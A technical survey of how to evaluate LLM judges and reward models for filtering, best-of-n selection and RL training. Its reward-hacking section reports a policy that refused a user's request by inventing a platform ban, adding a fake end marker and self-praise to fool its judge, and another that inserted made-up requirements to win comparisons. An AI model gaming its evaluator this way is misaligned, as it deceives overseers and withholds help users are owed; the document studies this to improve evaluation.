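The perfectly accurate reward model whose scores differed only slightly raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. In the first couple of passes through the data, training with an imperfect reward model even worked better than training with the true reward. This advantage disappeared with longer training, as the true reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect reward models and sometimes fell.

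After one pass through the data, the increase in true reward correlated with reward variance at 0.83 and with accuracy on the policy's answers at −0.28. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, and the one that ranks answers perfectly was built to have high accuracy and low variance, which explains much of the negative figure. Variance and accuracy on the policy's answers rank the five ordinary reward models in the same order, so these models can't show which of the two matters more.

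The last column of the table is the more practical warning, because a fixed test set usually contains answers from other models. A developer who chose by that column would pick the reward model trained on none of the policy's answers. Of the five, that model has the lowest reward variance and is the least accurate on the answers it would have to score in training. Razin and colleagues found that such reward models trained policies poorly and tended to make the true reward fall.

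They also tried four public reward models on several policies. Which reward model raised the true reward the most depended on the policy. The one with the lowest score on RewardBench had the highest reward variance for every policy, and high variance makes a policy learn quickly, even from wrong rewards. Training on it raised its own scores the most, but the true reward didn't rise in proportion because the reward model was often wrong.

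*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that accuracy is too coarse a measure for this reason. Accuracy treats every disagreement with the true reward as harmful, although errors affect training in different ways. In the two-answer gradient, for example, misjudging an answer that the policy almost never gives changes little, exaggerating a real difference speeds up learning, and preferring a common bad answer to a common good one trains the policy in the wrong direction. Accuracy counts a wrong order the same in the first and last cases, and doesn't register the exaggeration.

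### How far normalizing the scores helps

Razin and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that multiplying all scores by a constant, which enlarges small differences between them, didn't change the results. They suggest that when reward variance is low, the estimated gradient may be mostly noise, and multiplying the scores enlarges the noise too.

GRPO, a common training algorithm, instead rescales the scores separately for each prompt. It samples a group of answers and replaces each score $r_i$ with

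$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and the standard deviation are those of the group. In the two-answer case, the standard deviation in a large group is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}\,|r_1-r_2|$. Dividing the gradient by it leaves $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ in the direction of the higher score. The size of the difference has cancelled out, so Judges X and Y would teach equally fast.

That cancellation requires a judge that gives the same answer the same score every time. Suppose a judge scores good answers 0.1 points higher than bad ones on average, but each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. In a group of one good and one bad answer, the bad one gets the higher score 44% of the time. GRPO turns any difference between two scores into +1 and −1, so it pushes the policy in the wrong direction in 44% of groups and equally hard in the right direction in the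 other 56%. The average push is about a ninth of what a judge without random errors would give.

Normalizing also leaves small differences small when a group contains one very bad answer. If a judge scores four answers 8.2, 8.0, 8.0 and 1.0, the normalized scores are 0.62, 0.56, 0.56 and −1.73. The policy learns to avoid the last answer but learns almost nothing about which of the others is best.

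When all the answers in a group have the same score, there is no difference to enlarge, and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Judges with coarse scales often produce such ties, as the best-of-n experiments showed. Exact answer checkers, which score a solution 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise, also often produce ties on very hard and very easy problems. If a policy solves a problem 1% of the time, only 8% of groups of eight answers contain a correct one, and the policy learns nothing from the other 92%, even though the checker never makes a mistake.

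Normalizing scores therefore removes the effect of small differences when the judge is consistent and no single answer dominates the group, but not when the differences are small compared with the judge's noise. Razin and colleagues report that their theory's implications carried over to GRPO in experiments. However, their proofs cover only the objective without normalized scores, so a developer can't use them to work out how much of the slowdown remains after normalizing.

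### How well accuracy predicts the result of training

#### Reward models with flipped labels

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measured how closely accuracy tracks the outcome of training. They trained ten reward models on the same kind of preference data, flipping a different share of the labels in each training set so that the worse answer counted as the better one. They then treated each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect substitutes for it, which gave 90 combinations.

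For each combination, they optimized Llama-3-8B-Instruct against the substitute, once with best-of-n selection and once with PPO, a standard training algorithm. If $\pi$ is the policy optimized against the substitute, $\pi^*$ the policy optimized against the true reward, and $J$ the average true reward, their measure of success is

$$\frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_0)}$$

Like recovery in best-of-n selection, this measure is 1 if the substitute is as good as the true reward and 0 if optimizing against the substitute doesn't help.

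| Correlation between accuracy and success | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Spearman | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.66 | 0.47 |

More accurate reward models tended to give better results, but Wen and colleagues call the link weak because reward models with similar accuracy often led to quite different results. The link was weaker for PPO than for best-of-n selection, which changes the policy less.

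These figures may still be too favorable to accuracy. Real judges have consistent preferences, such as for long answers, that a policy can learn to exploit. Flipping labels at random makes a reward model noisier but doesn't give it such preferences. The 90 combinations also come from only ten reward models, so they contain less independent evidence than their number suggests.

#### Better ways to measure accuracy

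Wen and colleagues then varied the test set to see what would make accuracy a better predictor. The most informative pairs contained a mediocre answer and a bad one for best-of-n selection, and a very good answer and a mediocre one for PPO. PPO moves the policy towards answers with high true rewards, so the reward model has to score those accurately.

Testing the reward models on the policy's own answers didn't help consistently. It raised the Spearman correlation for PPO from 0.61 to 0.65 but lowered it for best-of-n from 0.75 to 0.64. These results seem to conflict with Razin and colleagues', but their reward models had learned from different kinds of answers, so a reward model could be good on one kind and bad on the other. Wen and colleagues' reward models differed mainly in the number of wrong labels, which probably hurt them on all kinds of answers.

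Matching the test set's topic to the intended use helped for best-of-n selection but not for PPO. Under PPO, a judge's accuracy on math prompts correlated at only 0.15 with success on math prompts, compared with 0.31 for its accuracy on safety prompts. This may be because training a policy on one type of prompt also changes its answers to the others.

Having more answers per prompt was a more reliable improvement. With five answers instead of two, the Spearman correlation between accuracy and success under PPO rose from 0.64 to 0.67, and the best of the other metrics reached 0.69. When the total number of answers was fixed, having more answers to fewer prompts was usually better, although the advantage shrank as the test set grew. But ranking five answers takes more human comparisons than ranking two. When Wen and colleagues held the number of comparisons constant, extra answers per prompt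 still helped predict best-of-n results but made no clear difference for PPO.

Calibration error matters for setting a filter's threshold, but it was almost unrelated to success, with correlations of 0.17 for best-of-n and 0.06 for PPO. It is therefore a poor metric for choosing a training judge.

#### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison between best-of-n selection and training with ordinary reward models. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real chatbot users. New prompts matter because a reward model can't have seen them and they don't overlap with the tests used to measure the trained policy.

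For most prompts, the reward model has to give the one correct answer a higher score than three incorrect ones, so guessing gets 25%. The benchmark covers six domains, and each has its own method for deciding which answers are correct:

| Domain | What the reward model has to recognize | How the answers got their labels |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Answers without factual errors | Two language models had to agree |
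| Precise instruction following | Answers that obey a rule, such as avoiding the letter "u" | Programs checked the rule |
| Math | Correct solutions | Majority vote, then a manual check |
| Safety | Proper refusals and proper help | A language model applied written criteria |
| Focus | Answers to the question asked | The wrong answers responded to an altered question |
| Ties | Any of several correct answers | Manual check |

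The ties domain comes closest to testing the size of score differences. It includes questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one, and if that gap is larger than the differences among the correct answers. In training, a reward model that strongly preferred "red" to "green" would teach the policy an arbitrary preference.

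Malik and colleagues first tested 113 reward models in best-of-n selection. Tulu 3 8B SFT, a small open model, wrote 16 answers to each question from seven tests of math, coding, knowledge and other skills, and each reward model picked one. The correlation of 0.87 between benchmark scores and best-of-n results comes from this test. Scores on the factuality domain predicted the results best, and scores on the math domain predicted math and coding results particularly well.

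They then used 17 of the reward models to train the same model with PPO and measured the results on nine tests. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1. A version trained directly on the preference data, without a reward model, averaged 60.3, and the best PPO run scored higher.

The benchmark was much less informative for training than for best-of-n selection. It could identify bad reward models, but those that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. Raising a reward model's score from 50 to 68 would have improved best-of-n selection a lot, with almost no benefit in training.

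Some reward models with top scores barely improved the policy. In some cases, the developers had built the reward model on Llama Instruct, while the policy was a Tulu model. In others, they had trained the reward model on different prompts from those used in PPO. The mismatch in starting models reduced performance the most, and the gap remained when Malik and colleagues changed the KL penalty.

It isn't clear why origin matters so much. A reward model may be better at separating the answers of a related policy, which would be consistent with the theory of reward variance. But benchmark scores still predicted best-of-n results, even though the same Tulu model wrote the answers. This suggests that the mismatched reward models could judge the policy's initial answers well enough, and that the problem in training came from small score differences or from answers the policy learned later.

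The method may also partly explain the plateau. For each reward model, Malik and colleagues report the best version of the policy from any point in the run, over a range of training settings. A reward model that ruins its policy late in training can therefore do as well in their results as one that doesn't. A developer without a reliable measure of quality wouldn't know when to stop training to get that best version.

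Malik and colleagues recommend that, instead of using the top reward model itself, developers use its training data and settings to train a model from the same family as their own policy.

#### Testing against human preference

These experiments used a reward model or a set of standard tests to check whether training had worked. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) trained language models against different reward models and had users of a large crowdsourcing platform compare the results instead. They also tested the reward models with 12 metrics across 12 domains, using both human preferences and questions with verifiable answers. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, uses these data to predict how much people will like a language model trained against a given reward model.

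This order of work is right for any metric meant to predict a training result, because a metric's usefulness depends on how well it predicts the outcome. However, twelve metrics in 12 domains give up to 144 possible predictors, and there are few outcomes to test them against because each requires a full training run. Some predictors will therefore correlate well with human preference by chance, so a promising metric needs a second test on newly trained policies.

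### When the policy learns to fool the judge

In reward hacking, the judge gives the policy's answers higher and higher scores while their true quality stagnates or falls. Even a judge whose errors are purely random will overrate high-scoring answers on average, because many of them scored high partly by luck.

Wen and colleagues work out this mildest case. They assume that the judge's score is the true reward plus independent random noise and that both follow normal distributions. If $\sigma_r^2$ is the variance of the true reward and $\sigma^2$ that of the noise, each point of higher score brings an expected true improvement of

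$$d = \frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma^2}$$

They compute the relation between $d$ and accuracy numerically, but it also has a simple formula. If $a$ is the judge's accuracy on pairs of answers, then $d = \sin^2\big(\pi(a - \tfrac{1}{2})\big)$. At 65% accuracy, 21% of the apparent improvement is real. That share rises to 50% at 75% accuracy and to 90% at 90% accuracy.

If real judges were like this, accuracy would be all a developer needed to know about their errors, and the true reward would never fall, since $d$ is always positive for a judge better than chance. In Wen and colleagues' best-of-n experiments, some combinations behaved roughly as expected. But when a reward model trained with 15% flipped labels served as the true reward, that reward fell under nearly all the substitutes as optimization became stronger, even though they were about as accurate as substitutes that caused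 no fall. Random noise can't explain a fall, so the substitutes must have given high scores to worse answers.

#### Reasoning and non-reasoning judges

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) show how badly an agreement score can predict a judge's performance as the source of reward in training. They used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the reference judge and had it score answers from 0 to 9. They then trained smaller judges, all versions of Qwen3, to give the same scores.

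Some of the small judges output only a score. The others reason in text before they score, which they learned first by imitating the reference judge's reasoning and then through reinforcement learning. Each small judge then supplied the reward for three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters, in runs of up to 1,200 steps. The reference judge scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts during training.

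Agreement in the table is Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100. Alpha is related to kappa and penalizes large score differences more than small ones. "Hacking" means that the training judge's scores rose while the reference judge's scores fell.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with reference judge | Result according to reference judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning, with criteria for each prompt | 89.7 | Hacking |
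| 8B, long reasoning | 89.3 | Very high scores |
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Hacking |
| 8B, medium reasoning | 86.0 | Moderate improvement |
| 8B, reasoning, but no imitation stage | 86.0 | Hacking |
| 4B, long reasoning | 85.9 | Very high scores |
| 4B, reasoning, but no imitation stage | 85.1 | Hacking |
| 8B, short reasoning | 79.9 | Hacking |

The judge with the highest agreement led to reward hacking, and a judge almost four points lower led to very high scores. Three judges with agreement of about 86 led to three different results. A developer who picked the judge with the highest agreement would have picked one of the failures, even though that judge used criteria written by the reference judge.

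Larger judges without reasoning delayed the hacking and let the policy reach a higher peak first, but neither they nor a KL penalty prevented it. By the end, most policies trained on these judges got the maximum score of 9 from their own judge.

#### What the high scores were for

The reference judge's scores for the policies trained with the 4B and 8B long-reasoning judges rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply. When Liu and colleagues read the answers of the Llama policy trained with the 4B judge, they found that it had learned a trick that produced its high scores.

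One user asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful. The policy refused, citing a platform ban on writing text. It then added a fake end-of-answer marker, a note praising the refusal as correct, and an invented rule banning exactly what the user had asked for. The reference judge treated the rule as genuine and gave the answer a 9. Liu and colleagues inspected 100 of the policy's answers, and all of them used this strategy.

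The policy had therefore become useless to people, although its scores from the reference judge were close to perfect. The reasoning judges were better only at predicting the reference judge's scores. By imitating its reasoning, they probably also acquired its weaknesses, so any answer that fooled them would fool the reference judge too. The judges without reasoning had different weaknesses, and the reference judge could recognize answers that exploited them.

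Arena-Hard, a more independent check, failed as well. On this benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a fixed opponent. It uses a different judge, different prompts, and comparisons instead of scores. The policy got 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 and just behind OpenAI's o3, but only 39.1% on difficult general prompts. The two Qwen policies scored much lower on the benchmark, so the trick doesn't always transfer to another judge.

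Training with a judge that compared pairs of answers produced a policy that exploited comparisons even more effectively. Each answer's reward was the share of the other answers in its group that it beat. On Arena-Hard, the policy scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on difficult prompts, close to o3 on both. It had learned to insert made-up requirements that its own answer met and the opponent's didn't. GPT-4.1 often treated these requirements as part of the user's request.

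Newer judges may detect these particular tricks, but even a Llama model with 8 billion parameters learned to use them against much stronger judges. A fixed test set is unlikely to contain such answers, because a model writes them only after hundreds of steps of training on the judge's rewards.

Liu and colleagues had seen similar tricks in preliminary runs and had warned against them in the judges' instructions. They later rewrote the reference judge's instructions to target this trick specifically, but the judge still failed to detect it. They suggest training judges on adversarial answers, updating their instructions during the run, or combining several judges, but they didn't test these remedies. Until such methods are shown to work, a developer who trains against an AI judge needs people to read and rate samples of the policy's answers throughout the run, including when the scores are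 highest.

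## Breaking results down by criterion, topic and type of error

A judge can do well on average and badly on some kinds of cases, even when it is tested with the right metric for its use. Malik and colleagues report nearly the same overall RewardBench 2 score for a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general language model, and QRM-Gemma-2-27B, a reward model. But their scores in the benchmark's six domains are quite different.

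| Domain | Prompts | Gemini 2.5 Flash | QRM-Gemma-2-27B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | 65.7 | 78.5 | −12.8 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | 55.3 | 37.2 | +18.1 |
| Math | 183 | 81.1 | 69.9 | +11.2 |
| Safety | 450 | 90.9 | 95.8 | −4.9 |
| Focus | 495 | 86.7 | 95.4 | −8.7 |
| Ties | 102 | 83.4 | 83.2 | +0.2 |
| Overall | 1,865 | 77.2 | 76.7 | +0.5 |

Gemini is the better choice for a developer who needs answers to follow exact rules, and QRM for one who worries about factual errors. GPT-4.1 has the highest factuality score of all the judges that Malik and colleagues list (82.9), but it ranks 13th overall.

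The overall ranking also depends on how one weights the domains. RewardBench 2 gives the six domains equal weight, so each of the 160 prompts with precise instructions counts about three times as much as each of the 495 focus prompts. If every prompt counted equally, QRM would lead 83.0 to 78.9.

A breakdown can also separate kinds of failure, such as choosing the wrong answer and not choosing at all. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026), one judge passed an overall test on 485 RewardBench 2 tasks, and its average over the six domains was above 0.8. On precise instructions, it preferred the correct answer in only 58 of 154 judgments. Another 91 were neutral, so it chose the wrong answer at most five times. This judge would make few mistakes as a filter that acts only on clear verdicts, but in best-of-n selection it would often have to choose at random.

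### A procedure for one use

A developer who has settled on a use and a metric can break the results down in five steps:

1. Choose the groups before looking at the judge's results. Good candidates are the topics, languages, criteria and types of error where a mistake would be costly or where there is a reason to expect one.
2. Assign every item to its groups without looking at the judge's verdicts. The judge under test shouldn't do this.
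3. Compute the metric for the use in each group, such as recall and the false-alarm rate for a filter.
4. Attach an interval to every figure.
5. Compare the worst group with the mean, and decide whether the use can tolerate the worst group's result.

Suppose a safety filter catches 60% of harmful answers about weapons and 95% of all other harmful answers. If weapons make up 5% of the harmful answers, the filter's overall recall is 93%, and it would still be 90% if the filter missed every harmful answer about weapons. A developer who sees recall broken down by topic can find this weakness and could then lower the threshold for weapons, send those answers to human reviewers, or use another judge for them.

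The groups need to be few, because each one needs its own labels, and they need to match decisions the developer can make. Knowing that a judge is weak on long, sarcastic answers is of little use if the product can't handle those answers differently.

### Safety criteria and types of harm

Safety is often recorded as a single yes/no label, which doesn't show whether a safe answer lacks a warning or a refusal is unhelpful. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, asked six language models to judge GPT-4o-mini's answers on six separate criteria. About 300 of the answers concerned automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance, and 56 concerned violence and other obvious harms.

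The table shows how much the six judges agreed with one another on the English answers, measured by raw agreement and by Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance.

| Criterion | Advice: raw agreement | Advice: alpha | Violence: raw agreement | Violence: alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 74% | −0.04 | 92% | 0.60 |
| Helpful | 90% | 0.19 | 90% | 0.78 |
| Refuses | 99.8% | 0.40 | 95% | 0.90 |
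| Gives warnings | 82% | 0.13 | 81% | 0.52 |
| Explains its decision | 77% | 0.54 | 77% | 0.52 |
| Culturally sensitive | 85% | 0.19 | 54% | 0.03 |

Someone who looked only at raw agreement would worry about the wrong criteria. Raw agreement on helpfulness is the same for both types of harm, but alpha is 0.19 for advice and 0.78 for violence. Explanations have one of the lowest raw agreement scores in the table, but the highest alpha of any criterion for advice.

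Like kappa, alpha can mislead when a label is rare. GPT-4o-mini almost never refused to give advice, and the table shows raw agreement of 99.8% and an alpha of 0.40. Those figures would result if three judges called a single answer a refusal, the other three didn't, and nobody flagged any other answer. This alpha may therefore reflect disagreement about one answer out of 300.

The alpha of −0.04 for safety may come mostly from one judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the advice unsafe because, by its reasoning, a language model shouldn't give such advice. If Haiku had rated 80% of the answers unsafe and the other five judges had rated every answer safe, raw agreement would be 73% and alpha about −0.15. That disagreement would be about policy, and a clearer instruction could settle it. Breaking the results down by judge can distinguish this pattern from random disagreement, which a single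 figure for all six judges can't do.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues also translated or reworded answers to check whether each judge's verdict stayed the same. Gemini 2.5 Flash called one answer safe in English but its Hindi translation unsafe for lack of warnings. In general, Gemini was better at noticing what an answer contained than what the answer left out. Some of the inconsistency may come from the machine translations.

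The study has no human labels, so it measures consistency, not accuracy. Some of the breakdown by language is also unreliable, because the French and Farsi figures for advice are identical on all six criteria, probably due to a copying error. Still, the results suggest where to collect human labels first. Agreement between judges is easy to measure, and in the cells where they disagree, at least some of them must be wrong.

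### Questions that the judge can't answer

A judge that doesn't know the answer to a question has to rely on how convincing the answers look. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, and the researchers added 40 math and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six language models answered all 200 questions, and three annotators labeled each answer as correct or incorrect. Five of the six models then served as judges.

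The judges had also answered the questions themselves, so Krumdick and colleagues could split each judge's results by whether its own answer was correct. The table shows the judges' kappa with the annotators on pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer.

| Judge | No reference: judge can answer | No reference: judge can't answer | Human reference: judge can answer | Human reference: judge can't answer |
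|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | 0.67 | −0.08 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.56 |

Without a reference answer, every judge was much worse at grading questions it couldn't answer itself, and Phi 4 did no better than chance on them. An overall kappa combines these questions with the ones the judge could answer, so it falls when the questions get harder, even if the judge hasn't changed.

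One could object that the second group is simply harder to judge for everyone. But a correct reference answer recovered most of the loss, which suggests that the judges mainly lacked the answer. Differences in prevalence can't explain the gap either, because every pair contained exactly one correct answer. (When the judges graded answers one at a time, prevalence could differ between the groups, so those kappas are harder to compare.)

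A judge's own answer is a poor substitute for a checked reference. When GPT-4o received its own answer as the reference, its kappa on the questions it had got wrong fell from 0.30 to 0.16. GPT-4 wrote the 40 references that came with MT-Bench, and 15 of them were wrong or inconsistent. A model's answer can still help when it is correct. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the average kappa for grading single answers was 0.46 without a reference, 0.61 with GPT-4o's answer and 0.69 with the human one.

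These judges are old, and newer ones can answer many more questions. The split is still useful because developers tend to test new models on questions that are hard for current ones. To apply it, a developer has the judge answer the test questions, checks its answers, and reports results separately for the questions it got right and those it got wrong.

### Failures that the developer plants

Some kinds of real failure are rare, and people may disagree about which kind a failure belongs to. A developer can avoid both problems by deliberately adding failures of known types. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RankJudge*, had GPT-5.5 write pairs of conversations about the same document. In each pair, one conversation has a single flaw, which appears in one turn and belongs to one of seven types. The judge has to pick the better conversation and name the flawed turn and the type of flaw.

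Tang and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model in which judges play against pairs, so that judges and pairs get ratings on the same scale. A judge with rating $j$ is fully right about a pair with rating $d$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(d-j)/400}}$$

The table applies this to a typical pair from each of four of the types, using Claude Opus 4.7's judge rating of 1510.

| Planted flaw | Pairs | Median rating of pairs | Chance that the judge is right |
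|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't ask what an ambiguous question means | 103 | 1525 | 48% |
| Buries the key point in a muddled answer | 30 | 1475 | 55% |
| Refuses a question that the document answers | 140 | 849 | 98% |
| Makes up an answer that the document lacks | 104 | 849 | 98% |

A single accuracy figure for this judge would depend mainly on the mix of flaws in the test.

Bad labels may explain part of the difference, however. The researchers checked a random 120 of the 703 pairs by hand and found 17 with a wrong or ambiguous label, 11 of them about missing clarification. A random sample of that size should contain about 23 pairs of that type, so nearly half of those checked had a bad label. The researchers removed the pairs with bad labels and then the hardest 5% of the rest, but some bad labels probably remain in the group that looks hardest. When a judge seems to fail on one group, it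 is worth checking that group for label errors before concluding that the judge is at fault.

The weaker judges also chose the category "evasive answer" too often. Evasive answers make up about 17% of the planted flaws, but the judge that overused this category the most named it in about 58% of cases. A developer who had this judge sort failures by type would conclude that the chatbot's main problem was evasiveness. The judge under test therefore shouldn't assign items to groups.

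The mix of planted flaws doesn't show how often each flaw occurs in real use, so an average over the planted types doesn't estimate real performance. The model that writes the flaws may also have an advantage in finding them. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the conversations instead, GPT-5.5 fell from second to seventh place among 21 judges, and Opus rose from 11th to third. The other 19 judges stayed in nearly the same order.

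### Clear and contested items

If several people label each item, a developer can also split the results by how much they agree. This split matters most when someone claims that an AI judge is as good as a person.

Suppose half the items in a test set are clear and half are contested. On clear items, a person matches the majority label 98% of the time and the judge 90%. On contested items, where people split 60 to 40, the person and the judge each match the majority label 60% of the time.

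| Share of contested items | Person | Judge | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63.8% | 63.0% | 0.8 points |
| 50% | 79.0% | 75.0% | 4.0 points |
| 0% | 98.0% | 90.0% | 8.0 points |

When most test items are contested, the judge looks as good as a person, but on clear items it makes five times as many errors as a person does. Contested items have little consensus to agree with, so they pull agreement scores for both the judge and the person towards the same low level. A test set with noisy labels therefore makes the judge look closer to human performance than it is.

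Dropping contested items is common, but it limits the result to the clear ones. Krumdick and colleagues removed the 14% of answers on which annotators reached no consensus or were mostly unsure, so their kappas apply only to answers whose correctness people could settle. Reporting results separately for clear and contested items keeps both in the evaluation.

### When separate criteria measure the same thing

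Breaking scores down by criterion helps only if the judge's scores for different criteria carry different information. If a judge forms an overall impression and then gives every criterion about the same score, scores on five criteria provide little more information than a score on one.

*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) reports signs of this on the Arena-Hard benchmark. Four judges compared each answer with one from the fixed opponent on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and gave an overall verdict. Most pairs of criteria had a rank correlation above 0.93.

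A correlation that high leaves little room for real differences between criteria. Let $r$ be the correlation between two scores and $\rho$ the reliability of each, meaning the share of its variance that isn't random error. If both scores have the same variance, the reliability of the difference between them is

$$\frac{\rho - r}{1 - r}$$

With $\rho = 0.95$ and $r = 0.93$, the reliability of the difference between the two scores is 0.02 / 0.07, or 29%. Even if each score is very reliable on its own, about 70% of the variation in the difference between correctness and style is noise. A developer who used such differences to judge a system's relative strengths would mostly be interpreting chance.

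Feuer and colleagues also tested whether the overall verdict followed from the criteria. They predicted the overall score $o$ from the five criterion scores $f_1, \dots, f_5$:

$$o = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{5} \beta_j f_j + \varepsilon$$

They also tried a version with squares and products of the scores. The criteria left 26% of the variance in verdicts unexplained for GPT-4o-mini, 45% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and about 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning. With reasoning, DeepSeek's figure fell to 71%.

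These two results seem to conflict, since criteria that nearly coincide should make the verdict easy to predict, but they probably apply at different levels. The correlations appear to compare how the criteria rank AI models, where averaging over many prompts removes most of the noise, while the regression is about single verdicts.

Neither result proves that the judges ignored their instructions. Good models tend to be better at most things, so human ratings of whole models might correlate strongly across criteria too. The instructions also required the judges to consider how much each criterion mattered for the type of question. A judge that did so would weight the criteria differently for different questions, so no fixed set of weights could fully explain its verdicts. The four judges are also weak by current standards.

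A developer can test more directly whether the judge scores two criteria separately. They can have people rate the same answers and check whether the human scores for the two criteria are less correlated than the judge's. They can also change one property of an answer at a time. If adding a factual error lowers the answer's style score as much as its correctness score, the judge isn't measuring the two separately.

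### Misperceiving a quality or weighting it differently

When a judge prefers a detailed but inaccurate answer, it may have missed the inaccuracy, or it may have detected it but given more weight to detail. Either error counts as one disagreement with people, but the two need different remedies.

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, separated the two on a large scale. They had 21 judges compare 50,013 pairs of answers, first overall and then on 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and level of detail. The judges assessed each attribute in a separate call and in both orders. For each judge, the researchers then fitted a logistic regression that predicts its overall choice from its attribute judgments:

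$$\Pr(\text{choose A}) = \sigma(b + w_1 d_1 + \dots + w_{87} d_{87})$$

Here $d_k$ is the judge's comparison of the two answers on attribute $k$, $w_k$ is the weight of that attribute, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ turns the sum into a probability. An error in $d_k$ is a misperception, while an unwanted $w_k$ is a difference in priorities.

Judges often agreed on the attributes even when they disagreed overall. On one pair of answers about home workouts, 19 judges split 8 to 11 on which was better. All 19 found answer B more specific, and all 18 that gave consistent verdicts on insight found answer A more insightful. Across the dataset, when two judges preferred different answers, they agreed on 86% of the attribute comparisons.

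This average hides weak agreement on the attributes where agreement matters most. When two judges preferred different answers, they agreed on harmfulness in 92% of comparisons, but on final-answer correctness in only 66% and factual accuracy in 64%, where guessing would give 50%. Many disagreements about which answer is better may therefore start with a disagreement about which one is correct, as one would expect from judges that can't answer the question themselves. Preferring an answer could also make a judge more likely to rate it correct.

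All these figures include only comparisons in which neither judge changed its choice when the order of the answers was swapped. This leaves out close cases and probably raises agreement. It may also explain why judges agreed on hallucination rate 89% of the time but on factual accuracy only 64%, even though the two attributes sound similar.

The weights also differ between judges. Gemma 3 27B, for example, weights empathy more heavily than correctness. When Cao and colleagues fitted each judge's weights on different halves of the data, they got nearly the same values, so the differences between judges aren't just noise.

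Wrong weights are relatively easy to fix. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's attribute judgments and fitted new weights to reference labels from each dataset. On new pairs, average agreement with the reference labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. They also compared this method with fine-tuning for four judges. With 256 labels per dataset, fitting new weights worked better for all four. With all the labels, fine-tuning worked better for three of them, perhaps because it can also change the attribute judgments.

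Changing the weight a judge gives each attribute can't fix errors in how it assesses those attributes. For example, if a judge is wrong about which answer is correct, giving correctness more weight makes its choices worse. The remedy is a reference answer, a tool such as a calculator, or a better model. A developer can find out whether a judge misjudges attributes or weights them badly by collecting human labels for a few important attributes along with the overall preference.

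### Finding groups that nobody planned for

Planned groups reveal only the weaknesses that someone thought to look for. To find others, a developer can read the judge's errors and sort them into types. If there are too many errors to read, a program can turn each item's text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, then cluster items with similar numbers.

Clustering all the items, not just the errors, is important because it shows the error rate for each topic. If a judge makes 50 errors on 1,000 test items, and 30 of those errors are on the 600 medical questions, its error rate is 5% on both medical and other questions. Looking only at the errors would make medical questions seem like a weakness.

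The clusters with the highest error rates then need a test on new items, because the developer picked them for their bad results. If a judge's true accuracy is 90% in each of ten clusters of 40 items, the worst cluster will show about 82% accuracy on average by chance alone. On 40 new items of the same kind, its expected accuracy is 90% again. A real weakness will show up in the new items too. The developer can simply set aside half of the labeled data for this test before looking for clusters.

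#### Controlled edits

A developer can also change one feature of an answer that shouldn't affect its quality, such as its length or formatting, and see whether the judge's score changes. One such edit, rewriting harmful answers as stories, made WildGuard miss six times as many of them.

Shin and Sala (2026), in *VoirDire*, explain why agreement between judges can't reveal such sensitivities. In their simplest model, a panel's scores for an answer are

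$$x = u\,q + v\,c$$

where $q$ is the answer's quality, $c$ is an irrelevant feature such as length, and $u$ and $v$ describe how strongly each judge reacts to the two. If $q$ and $c$ are independent and follow the same normal distribution, and the two reactions are equally strong and unrelated, exchanging the roles of quality and length leaves the pattern of scores unchanged. No number of answers can then show which of the two the judges are following.

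An edit that changes only length breaks this symmetry. The quality term is the same before and after the edit, so subtracting one score from the other leaves only the reaction to length and some noise. Shin and Sala use these differences to adjust the scores of a panel of judges and give less weight to those that react strongly to the edits.

On RewardBench 2, their method raised the panel's accuracy to 65.8%, from 60.5% with the best existing method. On a dataset of toxic comments, an existing method did slightly better, at 74.7% against 73.9%. All the judges were small, with at most 14 billion parameters.

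Making the edited pairs requires no human labels, but the argument holds only if the edits leave quality unchanged. Removing repetition shortens an answer and may also improve it, in which case the judge is right to raise its score. People should therefore compare the quality of the answers in a sample of the pairs. A developer who tries many edits and picks the one with the largest effect should also test it again on new answers.

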